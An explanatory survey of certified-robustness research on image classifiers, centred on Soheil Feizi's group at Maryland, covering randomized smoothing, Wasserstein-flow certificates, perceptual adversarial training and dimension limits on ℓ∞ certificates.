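# Certified robustness research in Soheil Feizi's group at the University of Maryland

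## What a robustness certificate guarantees and how voting produces one

Certified robustness is a branch of machine learning that builds classifiers (programs that sort inputs, such as images, into classes) and proves that an attacker who stays within stated limits cannot change their predictions. Soheil Feizi's group at the University of Maryland has worked on such proofs since 2019, largely for kinds of attack that earlier proofs did not cover.

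An attacker can usually change an image that a neural network classifies correctly so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network misclassifies it. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a small sticker that makes a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a yield sign.

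Designers tested early defences against the attacks known at the time, and other researchers then broke them with stronger ones. One defence broken this way was defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the outputs of a first. Some researchers also argued that adversarial examples would rarely work in the physical world, because small camera movements rotate and rescale the image, but others soon built attacks that survive rotation and scaling. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, held up best. But Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that even with adversarial training, a surviving prediction shows only that a specific attack failed to change it.

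A robustness certificate is a proof, for one input, that no attack of a stated kind and size can change the model's prediction. The proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, because it depends only on which changes the attacker may make, not on how the attacker finds them.

### Measuring an attack and a defence

Every certificate applies to a particular threat model, the set of changes the attacker may make. The most common threat model is an ℓp ball, all inputs within a fixed distance of the original, with p determining how distance is measured. Suppose an attacker takes a four-pixel greyscale image with brightness between 0 and 1, brightens one pixel by 0.3 and darkens another by 0.4. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the changes, 0.7. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the summed squares, 0.5. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest single change, 0.4, and the ℓ0 distance is the number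 of changed pixels, 2. A certificate that covers all changes up to a distance of 0.5 therefore covers this attack if it uses ℓ2 distance, but not if it uses ℓ1.

Suppose a classifier gets eight of ten such images right. Its clean accuracy, the share of unattacked test inputs it classifies correctly, is 80%. For the eight correct images, its certificates reach ℓ1 sizes of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Certified accuracy at a given attack size is the share of all test inputs that the classifier gets right with a certificate of at least that size. Here it is 50% at size 0.5 and 40% at size 0.7. Median certified robustness is the largest attack size at which certified accuracy is still at least 50%, which here is 0.5.

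The two misclassified images count against the classifier at every attack size, no matter how stable its wrong answers are. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) records the certified robustness of such an image as "not applicable". Certified accuracy is only a lower bound on accuracy under attack, so the hypothetical classifier is guaranteed to withstand an attack of size 0.7 on four images out of ten and may well withstand it on more.

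### Limiting what an attacker can do to a vote

The first certificates came from analysing the network itself. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods, which determine whether an attack exists, had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes). Methods that give only a conservative bound scaled further, but none had proved feasible on ImageNet, the field's standard large test, which contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

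Randomized smoothing avoids this by using only the network's outputs. It starts with an ordinary model, the base classifier, and makes many copies of the input, each altered at random, typically by adding noise to every pixel. The base classifier assigns a class to each copy, which counts as one vote. The whole procedure is called the smoothed classifier, and it outputs the class with the most votes. The certificate depends on the vote margin, which is the number of votes for the winner minus the number for the runner-up.

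Levine and Feizi explain that if the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, almost any noisy copy of the original image could equally well have come from the attacked image. The two images produce nearly the same population of noisy copies, so they must receive nearly the same votes. If the winner leads by more than the attack can shift, it still wins.

How much the votes can shift depends on the noise. Lecuyer and colleagues gave the first such guarantee at ImageNet scale using differential privacy, a theory of randomising a computation on a database so that changing one record barely affects the output. They treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. For ℓ1 attacks they used Laplace noise, whose probability density at a value z is proportional to e^(−|z|/b), where b is the noise scale. Shifting one pixel by d changes the density of any noisy value of that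 pixel by a factor of at most e^(|d|/b). These factors multiply across pixels, so an attack of ℓ1 size L changes the density of any noisy image by a factor of at most e^(L/b).

The same factor limits the votes. Write p_A for the winner's share of the votes and p_B for the runner-up's. At worst the attack shrinks p_A to p_A·e^(−L/b) and inflates p_B to p_B·e^(L/b). The winner therefore survives whenever

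p_A > e^(2L/b) · p_B,

which, solved for the attack size, gives L < (b/2)·ln(p_A/p_B).

If the noise scale b is 0.5 and the winning class gets 80% of the votes on the four-pixel image to the runner-up's 10%, the certificate covers changes up to an ℓ1 size of about 0.52, so it does not cover the attack of size 0.7. Doubling b would double the certified size if the vote shares stayed the same, but they seldom do, because heavier noise makes the copies harder to classify.

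Cohen and colleagues did the corresponding work for ℓ2 attacks and Gaussian noise, the familiar bell curve with standard deviation σ. The multiplicative argument breaks down here, since far out in the tails the ratio between two shifted bell curves grows without limit. They asked a different question: among all the base classifiers that give the winner a share of at least p_A on the original image, which one gives it the smallest share on the attacked image? The answer is a classifier that cuts the space of images in two with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For that worst case, an attack of ℓ2 size L leaves the winner with a share of

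Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − L/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. This share stays above one half as long as L < σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5, a share of 80% yields a certified size of 0.42 and a share of 99% yields 1.16. The bound is tight, in the sense that nobody who knows only the vote shares can certify a larger ℓ2 ball, because the flat-boundary classifier fits the same shares and fails just outside it.

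Neither derivation assumes anything about the base classifier, so the method works with networks of any size or design. But the base classifier must classify noisy inputs consistently, or the vote will not produce a clear majority. Lecuyer and colleagues found that certified accuracy fell close to zero when they trained without noise, and Cohen and colleagues also trained on noisy images.

### Counting a sample of the votes

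Both formulas depend on the true vote shares over every possible draw of noise, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues supplied a two-part sampling procedure that many later papers reuse, including several from Maryland.

Their PREDICT routine returns only a class. It classifies a batch of noisy copies and runs a statistical test on the counts for the top two classes. It abstains if the lead is too small to be sure which class would win with unlimited votes. They set the test so that the chance of returning any class other than the true winner is at most 0.1%. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies each, 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000.

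The second routine, CERTIFY, also returns an attack size. It draws 100 copies to guess the winning class, then a fresh 100,000 to estimate that class's share of the votes. From this second sample it computes a lower confidence bound, which the true share exceeds with 99.9% confidence. It assumes that all remaining votes go to a single rival class. If the bound is above one half, CERTIFY puts it into the formula and returns the certified size; otherwise it abstains. For each image, there is at most a 0.1% chance that it returns a size within which the smoothed classifier is not stable.

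High confidence requires many copies. Even if all 100,000 receive the same class, the bound on that class's share stays slightly below 100%, which caps the certified size at roughly 4σ. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics card, compared with 0.15 seconds for a prediction from 100 copies. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, identify this computing time as an obstacle for systems that must decide quickly, such as autonomous vehicles. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, accepted a weaker guarantee for less computation, using 1,000 copies to pick the class and 10,000 to bound its share, at 95% confidence.

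Accuracy suffers as well. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet test images in 2019, choosing for each attack size the noise level that did best there:

| ℓ2 attack size | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Clean accuracy | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |
| Noise level σ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A change with an ℓ2 size of 1.0 can turn one pixel from black to white, or shift a thousand pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. Random guessing would score 0.1%, so a certified accuracy of 37% against every change of that size was an achievement. But the classifier that reached it had clean accuracy ten points lower than the classifier with the lightest noise, and it still gave no guarantee for most images.

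### Outside the guarantee

A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can be wrong. In the two formulas, p_A is the winning class's share of the votes, whether or not that class is correct. Certified accuracy can exclude stable errors on a test set because the labels are known. Without labels in deployment, a user can conclude from a large certified size only that nearby images would get the same prediction.

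A certificate also does not cover changes that the threat model leaves out. The University of Maryland's *PhD Proposal* notice on the robustness and understandability of deep models describes the "Shadow Attack", which makes changes that are large in ℓp distance but that people do not notice. The altered image ends up deep inside the region of a wrong class, so the certified network issues a certificate along with the wrong label. The certificate is still mathematically correct, because images close to the altered one do get the same label. But the attacker has moved the image further than the original image's certificate covered, and the user, who sees only the altered image, cannot tell.

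Voting also leaves two smaller gaps. An attacker who stays just inside the certified size can still push the vote close to a tie and make PREDICT abstain, which may do enough damage if the system has to act. The lack of a certificate also does not mean that an attack exists, because the formulas assume the worst base classifier that fits the vote shares, and the real one is usually more robust.

### The Maryland group

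How useful a certificate is depends on its threat model, and Feizi's group did much of its work on models other than the ℓp ball. Feizi joined Maryland in 2018 and runs its Reliable AI Lab. According to AI Engineer's *Soheil Feizi*, he also founded a company, RELAI, in 2024 to apply reliability research to AI agents. His own page, *Reliable & Trustworthy AI*, describes his subject as the robustness, generalizability and interpretability of predictive and generative AI. His students have moved towards language models; Pournemat, for example, studies how to make them reason more reliably and efficiently. The work on certificates is mostly earlier, and the first paper about them on Feizi's page dates from February 2019. Alexander Levine, who finished his doctorate in August 2023, wrote a series of them with Feizi. Levine's publications include Wasserstein smoothing, randomized ablation and a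 patch defence, all from 2020, followed in 2021 by Deep Partition Aggregation against poisoned training data and an ℓ1 certificate that needs no random sampling. Feizi's page also lists improved ℓ2 certificates. Aounon Kumar, whom Feizi and Tom Goldstein advised, worked on certificates for structured outputs, reinforcement learning and shifted data between 2021 and 2023, and lists a 2024 certificate for language-model prompts with Feizi among the co-authors. Wenxiao Wang took up data poisoning in 2022 with Finite Aggregation and the Lethal Dose Conjecture, and Keivan Rezaei followed in 2023 with Run-Off Election.

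## Wasserstein smoothing against shifted pixel intensity

Shifting an image one pixel to the right barely changes how it looks, but it can change nearly every pixel value, so it counts as a large attack under every ℓp distance. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed a threat model that instead measures attacks by the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance. This is the smallest possible total of intensity moved times distance moved when turning one image into another. Levine and Feizi published the first certificate for this threat model later the same year.

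### The distance and the attack

The definition starts by scaling both images so that the pixel values of each add up to 1. A transport plan Π then lists, for every pair of pixels i and j, the amount of intensity Π(i,j) that goes from i to j. The amounts leaving pixel i must add up to its old value, and the amounts arriving at pixel j must add up to its new one. Moving one unit from i to j costs C(i,j), the distance between the two pixels. The Wasserstein distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

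W(x, x′) = min over Π of Σ Π(i,j) · C(i,j).

Moving 10% of an image's intensity by one pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.1, as does moving 5% of it by two pixels. Wong and colleagues compare this with ℓ∞ distance on a six-pixel image. Shifting the image's bright half one pixel to the right is a small Wasserstein change, although some pixels go from one extreme to the other. Turning every pixel slightly greyer is a small ℓ∞ change, but it moves intensity halfway across the image.

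Their attack repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, then replaces the result with the nearest image inside the permitted distance. A short formula finds that nearest image for ℓp distances, but Wasserstein distance requires solving an optimisation problem with one unknown for every pair of pixels. That is 614,656 unknowns even for MNIST's 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Wong and colleagues solved an approximate version with a modified Sinkhorn iteration, a fast method that repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of a matrix, and let intensity move only within a 5×5 neighbourhood.

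With this attack, an ordinary MNIST classifier failed on half the images at an attack size of 0.5 and on 94% at size 1. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 3% at size 0.1. Adversarial training raised accuracy under that attack to 76%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 80.7%.

Wong and colleagues also explained why the certificates of the time could not cover their attack. Many of those methods first compute the range of values each pixel can take, then pass these ranges through the network layer by layer. But an attacker can empty any individual pixel into its neighbours, or fill it from them, within a small Wasserstein distance, so each pixel's range includes every possible value. Randomized smoothing does not need these ranges.

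### Turning moved intensity into an ℓ1 problem

Levine and Feizi describe the difference between two images by how much intensity crosses each boundary between neighbouring pixels. They call a full list of these amounts a local flow plan.

Take a row with values 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and suppose the attacker moves 0.1 from the first pixel to the third, leaving 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The running totals of the original row are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, and those of the attacked row are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. The differences are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. Each difference is the net flow across the boundary to the right of that pixel, because intensity can leave the left part of the row only by crossing that boundary. In symbols,

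δ_i = (x_1 + … + x_i) − (x′_1 + … + x′_i).

The sizes of the flows add up to 0.2, which equals the 0.1 of intensity moved times the two pixels it travels. In general, the Wasserstein distance between any two rows is the ℓ1 norm of the flow between them. Every transport plan must carry at least |δ_i| across boundary i, and each unit travels one pixel per boundary it crosses, so the total intensity times distance is at least Σ|δ_i|. A plan that moves no more than necessary achieves this minimum.

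In two dimensions, many flows produce the same change. For example, sending 0.1 around a square of four pixels leaves the image unchanged but adds 0.4 to the ℓ1 norm. The equality therefore holds for the smallest flow that turns one image into the other. Levine and Feizi's proof measures distance in city blocks, so a move of two pixels across and one down has length 3, the same as three hops between neighbours. Ling and Okada had proved in 2007 that a problem restricted to such hops has the same minimum as the full transport problem. If 0.3 crosses the boundary between two pixels to the right and 0.1 crosses it to the left, a net flow of 0.2 to the right produces the same change with a smaller ℓ1 norm. Keeping only net flows leaves one number per boundary, or 1,512 numbers for an MNIST image.

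The remaining step is to define the classifier on flows instead of images. Some flow d turns a uniform grey image into the original image x. If the attacked image is within Wasserstein distance ρ of x, then d plus a change of ℓ1 size at most ρ turns the grey image into the attacked one. The classifier takes a flow as input, applies it to the grey image and labels the result. The Wasserstein attack is then an ordinary ℓ1 attack on the classifier's input, so Lecuyer and colleagues' certificate for Laplace noise applies directly.

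The defender does not need to compute d or solve a transport problem. Flows add, so applying d and then a noisy flow to the grey image gives the same result as applying the noisy flow to x. To make a noisy copy, the defender draws one random Laplace value for each boundary, subtracts it from the pixel on one side and adds it to the pixel on the other. Some pixels may become negative, but the total stays at 1. For colour images, the defender does this separately in the red, green and blue channels, which is enough because the attack does not move intensity between channels.

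### The certified size and its ceiling

Lecuyer and colleagues' condition was p_A > e^(2L/b)·p_B, with L the ℓ1 size of the attack and b the noise scale. Levine and Feizi make three substitutions. They state the noise by its standard deviation σ, and for Laplace noise b = σ/√2. Like Cohen and colleagues, they count all remaining votes for one rival, so a winner with share p faces a rival with 1 − p. And they convert city blocks into straight lines, since Wong and colleagues' attack charges straight-line distance. A diagonal step costs 2 in city blocks and √2 in a straight line, which is the worst ratio possible on a grid, so an attack of straight-line size ρ has a city-block size of at most √2·ρ. Putting L = √2·ρ and b = σ/√2 into the exponent gives 4ρ/σ. The prediction is certified when

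p ≥ e^(4ρ/σ) · (1 − p), that is, when ρ ≤ (σ/4) · ln(p/(1 − p)).

With σ = 0.01 and a vote share of 99%, the certified size is 0.0025 × ln 99, or about 0.0115. An attacker can move roughly 1% of the image's intensity by one pixel, or 0.1% by eleven pixels, without changing the prediction.

Sampling limits the certified size, as it does with Gaussian noise. With Levine and Feizi's 10,000 copies, even a unanimous vote establishes a share of only 99.97%, so the certified size cannot exceed 2.03σ, or 0.02 for σ = 0.01. Ten times as many copies would raise this limit by only 28%, because it depends on the logarithm of the sample size. More noise raises the limit in proportion, but only while the base classifier can still recognize the images.

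### Why noise on flows does less damage

A simpler defence was already available. Moving one unit of intensity by one pixel lowers one pixel and raises another, so it changes the ℓ1 distance by at most 2. Ordinary ℓ1 smoothing, with independent Laplace noise on every pixel, therefore certifies a Wasserstein size of half its ℓ1 size. By formula alone this is worse than the flow certificate only by a factor of √2. Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST show a larger difference:

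| Noise σ | Clean accuracy, flow noise | Clean accuracy, pixel noise | Median certified robustness, flow noise | Median certified robustness, pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.7% | 98.9% | 0.0101 | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 98.0% | 97.4% | 0.0132 | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 94.0% | 91.1% | 0.0095 | 0.0030 |

At σ = 0.01, the flow certificate is two and a half times as large as the pixel certificate. The extra gain comes from the base classifier, which correctly labelled 95% of single noisy images with flow noise and 89% with pixel noise.

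Levine and Feizi offer an explanation. Suppose the classifier relies on the total intensity of a k×k pixel region, for instance to tell whether a stroke of a digit passes through it. Pixel noise adds k² independent random numbers to that total, so its variance is k²σ². Flow noise inside the region cancels, because whatever one pixel loses, its neighbour gains. Only flows across the region's edge change the total, and the edge has 4k pixel boundaries, so the variance is 4kσ². For a 12×12 region, the variance is 48σ² with flow noise and 144σ² with pixel noise. For regions less than four pixels across, flow noise gives the larger variance, and for a single pixel it is four times as large. The accuracy figures suggest that digits depend more on the larger regions.

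The sampling ceiling also limits some of the certificates in the table. At σ = 0.005 the ceiling is 0.0101, which equals the median, so all 10,000 votes agreed for at least half of the test images. At σ = 0.01 the median is below the ceiling of 0.02, and at σ = 0.02 the loss of votes from the added noise outweighs the gain in certificate size.

On CIFAR-10 the best median was 0.000223, about sixty times smaller than on MNIST, at σ = 0.0002 and a clean accuracy of 77.6%. Part of the difference comes from the scaling. A CIFAR-10 image divides a total intensity of 1 among 3,072 colour values, and the certified size amounts to moving about two thirds of one average value by one pixel, compared with about ten average values on MNIST, which has 784 pixels. Lighter noise kept more accuracy, 87.0% at σ = 0.00005, but the median fell to 0.000101, again the ceiling.

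### The gap between the proof and the attacks

Levine and Feizi also attacked their smoothed classifier with Wong and colleagues' method. An attacker can't tell from a vote count which changes to an image would raise the classifier's error, so they aimed the attack at the average of the base classifier's class probabilities over 128 noisy copies. They then checked each result with a full vote of 10,000 and counted an abstention as a success for the attacker.

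On MNIST, the smoothed classifier resisted attacks of every size better than an unprotected network. It also did better than Wong and colleagues' adversarial training against small attacks, but worse against large ones. The median attack size that the smoothed classifier withstood was about a hundred times its median certified size. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, smoothing again did better than the unprotected network but worse than adversarial training.

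Such a gap can mean that the certificate is too cautious or that the attack is too weak, and here the attack turned out to be weak. In *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) checked the attack's approximate step on two random vectors 0.797 apart. Moving one vector to the edge of a ball of radius 0.5 around the other should leave them exactly 0.5 apart, but the Sinkhorn method left them 0.267 to 0.437 apart, depending on its settings, so the attack used only part of the change it was allowed. Wu and colleagues replaced the approximation with an exact method and attacked unprotected networks again. On CIFAR-10 at size 0.005, accuracy fell to 3.4%, compared with 65.6% under the best-tuned version of the old attack. On MNIST at size 0.5, accuracy fell to zero, compared with 40.1% under the old attack's original settings.

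The stronger attack also erased much of adversarial training's apparent lead. An MNIST network trained on the old attack's examples had 0.6% accuracy at size 0.5 when Wu and colleagues tested it against the old and new attacks together. Training on the new attack's examples raised that to 59.7%. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result with a different fix in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*. They found that Wong and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network scored 91% under the original attack and 8% under their own at a size of about 0.26.

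These results do not change Levine and Feizi's certified sizes, but they do affect the empirical comparisons, which used the weaker attack. The hundredfold gap would probably shrink under a stronger one. The new results also allow a fairer comparison with the certified sizes. Wu and colleagues reduced an unprotected CIFAR-10 network to 30.3% accuracy with attacks of size 0.001, between four and five times the smoothed classifier's median certified size. On MNIST, attacks of size 0.1, about eight times the certified median, left 63.4% accuracy. The certified sizes are therefore well below the sizes of attacks that break ordinary networks, but not a hundred times smaller.

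### Whether the distance fits real changes

Hu and colleagues also found a fault in the threat model, which ignores brightness because the Wasserstein distance compares images after scaling them to the same total intensity. When they divided every pixel of the MNIST test images by 30, which leaves the distance at zero, Wong and colleagues' adversarially trained network misclassified 86% of the images. Levine and Feizi prove their theorem for images already scaled to a total of 1, so a smoothed classifier that rescales each input first would give a dimmed image the same votes as the original. For other classifiers, the threat model has to exclude dimming, which Hu and colleagues do by requiring the attacked image to keep its total intensity and every pixel to stay within the valid range.

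The range requirement also corrects an error in the attacks. Wong and colleagues' attack clipped pixel values that had grown too bright, and Levine and Feizi's evaluation kept this step. Clipping removes intensity, so the clipped image may lie outside the permitted distance. The original attack rarely exceeded this limit because it often used less than half of it. When Hu and colleagues clipped the results of stronger attacks, the images exceeded the limit by 50% on average.

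Their most serious objection concerns the purpose of the threat model. Wong and colleagues had proposed it because it covers shifts, rotations and distortions that ℓp distances miss. Hu and colleagues trained networks on their stronger Wasserstein attack and tested them on such changes. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results below, the ordinary network is the one without this training:

| Change | Ordinary network | Wasserstein-trained network |
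|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shift by 10% of the width | 85.8% | 82.3% |
| MNIST, rotation by 20° | 91.9% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10, shift by 20% of the width | 93.6% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation by 20° | 64.1% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, blur three pixels wide | 35.1% | 69.5% |

The training helped substantially against blur on CIFAR-10 and a little against the largest rotation there, but it mostly lowered accuracy elsewhere. Part of the loss comes from the trained networks' lower clean accuracy, which was 84.4% compared with 94.8% on CIFAR-10.

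Hu and colleagues give two possible reasons. Current defences may cover too small a distance, and the threat model may be too permissive. A shift moves all the intensity in one direction, and a blur spreads it evenly outwards, but a Wasserstein attacker can move neighbouring pixels' intensity in unrelated directions. A defence that must handle all these movements uses its capacity on changes that no camera produces. Hu and colleagues suggest requiring the movement to be smooth, but the natural formulation makes the optimisation problem non-convex, which rules out the fast methods.

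Hu and colleagues' measurements also show that the certificates cover much smaller changes than ordinary shifts and blurs. On average, shifting an MNIST image by 5% of its width changes it by a Wasserstein distance of 1.0, about 75 times the median certified distance. A blur three pixels wide, the mildest change they measured, has a distance of 0.3, more than twenty times the median. The 5% shift also measures 1.0 on CIFAR-10, but Hu and colleagues add up three colour channels that each total 1. On Levine and Feizi's scale, that shift is about 0.33, some 1,500 times the distance Levine and Feizi certified.

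### Extensions and recent certificates

In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023) extended the flow argument from images to electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity over time. Each recording is a single row of numbers, so its flows are unique and the certificate loses nothing in converting city-block distance to straight-line distance. Even so, they found that the defence was limited in many cases, though it improved accuracy somewhat against their attack, and they called for a stronger certificate designed for such data. In *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2023) instead use Wasserstein distance to compare whole data distributions.

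The certificate could also improve if a sharper ℓ1 guarantee replaced Lecuyer and colleagues'. The flow argument would not need to change, provided the new guarantee allows inputs of unlimited size. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory for deriving smoothing guarantees in norms other than ℓ2.

Three recent papers discuss smoothing without considering shifted pixel intensity. *Position* (2025), a critique of how much security certificates provide, describes smoothing as a guarantee against additive changes, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) introduces it through Gaussian noise and the ℓ2 ball. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) report a persistent gap between certified and empirical robustness, like the one Levine and Feizi measured. They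 narrow it with less conservative confidence intervals and with bounds on how quickly the network's output can change.

### Perceptual training without a proof

Feizi's group also tried to cover shifts, recolouring and noise with a single threat model. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) start from the set of all changes that people cannot notice. Nobody can compute that set, so they approximate it with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), a distance that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. LPIPS runs both images through a neural network, scales the intermediate values at each position and layer to a common size, and takes the ℓ2 distance between the results. In a study with paid online participants, Laidlaw and colleagues found that this distance agreed well with people's judgements across seven kinds of attack.

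They then wrote attacks that search for misclassified images within a given LPIPS distance of the original. The stronger attack reduced the accuracy of the most robust classifier they studied to 2.4% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They used a faster version of it to generate examples for perceptual adversarial training, then tested the resulting network against ℓ2, ℓ∞, spatial, recolouring and JPEG-based attacks, none of which were used in training. The network classified 32.5% of ImageNet-100 images correctly under all five, compared with 12.3% for a network trained on ℓ2 attacks and 0.5% for one trained on ℓ∞ attacks.

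Perceptual training thus protects against far more kinds of change than the flow certificate, and against much larger ones. But its 32.5% was measured against five particular attacks and has not been proven to hold against others. Adversarial training against Wasserstein attacks had looked strong on the same kind of evidence until Wu and colleagues improved the attack. The perceptual threat model also leaves out visible changes that do not alter what the image depicts, such as a sticker on a road sign.

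## Why noise weakens with image size, and hiding pixels instead

The ℓ1 certificate of Lecuyer and colleagues and the ℓ2 certificate of Cohen and colleagues depend only on the noise scale and the vote shares, so neither shrinks merely because an image has more pixels. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that ℓ∞ certificates from the usual kinds of noise do shrink as images grow. Levine and Feizi had already built a smoothing method that adds no noise, to defend against attackers who change only a few pixels.

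### The limit on independent noise

The theorem applies when the defender draws the noise for each input value independently from one continuous distribution, symmetric around zero and with standard deviation σ. An image has d such values, three for each colour pixel. Suppose the winner has at least half the votes and p is above 2. Then no certificate that uses only the vote shares p_A and p_B can cover an ℓp size greater than

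σ / (2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/p)) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

For ℓ∞ the term 1/p is zero, so the limit shrinks as 1/√d.

The proof needs only one badly chosen base classifier, which adds up all the values in the noisy image and picks a class by whether the total is low or high. An attacker who raises every value by ε raises the total by εd. The noise changes the total much less, with a standard deviation of only σ√d, because independent draws partly cancel. The attack therefore shifts the total by ε√d/σ standard deviations, so an ε of a few times σ/√d is enough to reverse the vote. Changing the shape of the noise doesn't help, because the sum of many independent draws is close to a bell curve regardless.

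A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and an ImageNet image at the usual 224×224 pixels has 150,528, or 49 times as many. Suppose values run from 0 to 1, the noise added to each has a standard deviation σ of 0.25, and an attacker brightens every value by 1/255. On CIFAR-10, the sum of the values rises by 12, which is less than the standard deviation of the summed noise, 14. On ImageNet, the sum rises by 590, about six times the corresponding standard deviation of 97.

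Changing each of an image's d values by ε gives a change of ℓ2 size ε√d, so dividing Cohen and colleagues' ℓ2 certificate by √d turns it into an ℓ∞ certificate. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same ℓ2 certificate gives an ℓ∞ certificate smaller by a factor of √49, or 7. With σ = 0.25 and a vote share of 99%, the ℓ2 certificate is 0.58, which covers ℓ∞ changes of up to 2.7 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 but only 0.4 levels on ImageNet. Ordinary image files store whole levels, so the ImageNet ℓ∞ certificate rules out no attack that could be saved in such a file.

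This conversion is close to the best available, because for any p above 2 the size it certifies shrinks with d at the same rate as the theorem's upper limit. Kumar and colleagues also proved a tighter limit for a family of noise distributions that includes Laplace and Gaussian noise. That limit stays within a constant factor of the Gaussian certificate when the vote is nearly unanimous. Noise drawn uniformly from a fixed range does worse, with an ℓ∞ limit that shrinks as 1/d however clear the vote is.

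The limit depends on the vote shares, so a shape of noise that the base classifier handles well might still raise those shares enough to make up for the factor of d. Kumar and colleagues looked for such a shape on CIFAR-10, training a new network for each shape and strength of noise and testing on 500 images. The winning class's vote share for the median image depended on the variance of the noise and hardly at all on its shape.

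Cohen and colleagues had argued that larger images tolerate more noise, because averaging neighbouring pixels cancels part of it. If σ could grow in proportion to √d without reducing the top class's share of the votes, the ℓ∞ certificate would not shrink. Kumar and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10 images at 8×8, 16×16 and 32×32 pixels, and the certificates grew with resolution, even for p above 2. But these were the same pictures at different resolutions, and in practice larger images usually come with harder tasks. At σ = 0.25, the ℓ2 certificates on ImageNet were not substantially larger than on CIFAR-10, and the certificates for higher p fell almost as fast as the formula predicts.

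### What it costs to get around the limit

The theorem does not rule out larger certificates that use more information than the top two vote shares. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues argue in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) that this missing information is the main problem. A certificate assumes the worst base classifier that fits the vote shares, so it can be far too cautious. In one of their examples, the rival class occupies only a thin cone of the input space, so the smoothed prediction is not at risk of changing. Yet the certificate from a single noise distribution still falls towards zero as the dimension grows.

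They propose collecting votes under several noise distributions. The noise used for smoothing stays the same, so accuracy does not suffer, and the extra votes narrow down which classifiers are consistent with the results. With enough distributions, the certificate can come arbitrarily close to the smoothed classifier's true robustness. But the number of distributions their construction needs grows exponentially with d, unless the defender already knows something about the classifier's decision boundary.

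Their experiment on CIFAR-10 tested only whether certificates could be improved. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, the winning class's share of the votes rose when they widened the noise slightly, which cannot happen where the single-noise certificate is already the best possible. Mohapatra and colleagues, and separately Levine and colleagues, obtained larger certificates by measuring how the vote share changes around the image, though Ettedgui and colleagues say that even the first derivatives take an extreme amount of computation.

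Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, smooth two smaller images instead of one large one. Each half-image takes one diagonal pair of pixels from every 2×2 block, and a separate classifier runs on noisy copies of each half. An attacker who changes the two halves by ℓ2 distances a and b can change the result only if a + b reaches a fixed threshold. The ℓ2 size of the whole attack is √(a² + b²), which is never less than (a + b)/√2. If both halves have the same vote share as the full image, the certified size is therefore √2 times larger.

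Using the same basic training method, they raised certified accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.5 from 42.4% to 50.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.4% to 52.0% on ImageNet. But each classifier receives only half the pixels, and clean accuracy fell under heavy noise, from 57.2% to 54.0% on ImageNet at σ = 0.5.

Xia and colleagues present splitting the image as a remedy for ℓ2 certificates that shrink as 1/√d, but that shrinkage seems to contradict Cohen and colleagues' formula. Xia and colleagues start from a bound that multiplies 1/√d by the radius of a ball containing most of the noise. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, that radius grows as √d, so the bound doesn't shrink. They illustrate the decline by setting σ to 1/√d, which makes the noise weaker as the image grows. Splitting the image therefore gains at most a constant factor, and the sevenfold ℓ∞ gap between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet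 remains.

Kumar and colleagues recommended adapting the noise to each input. According to Xia and colleagues, Súkeník and colleagues proved in 2022 that this approach also works less well in high dimensions.

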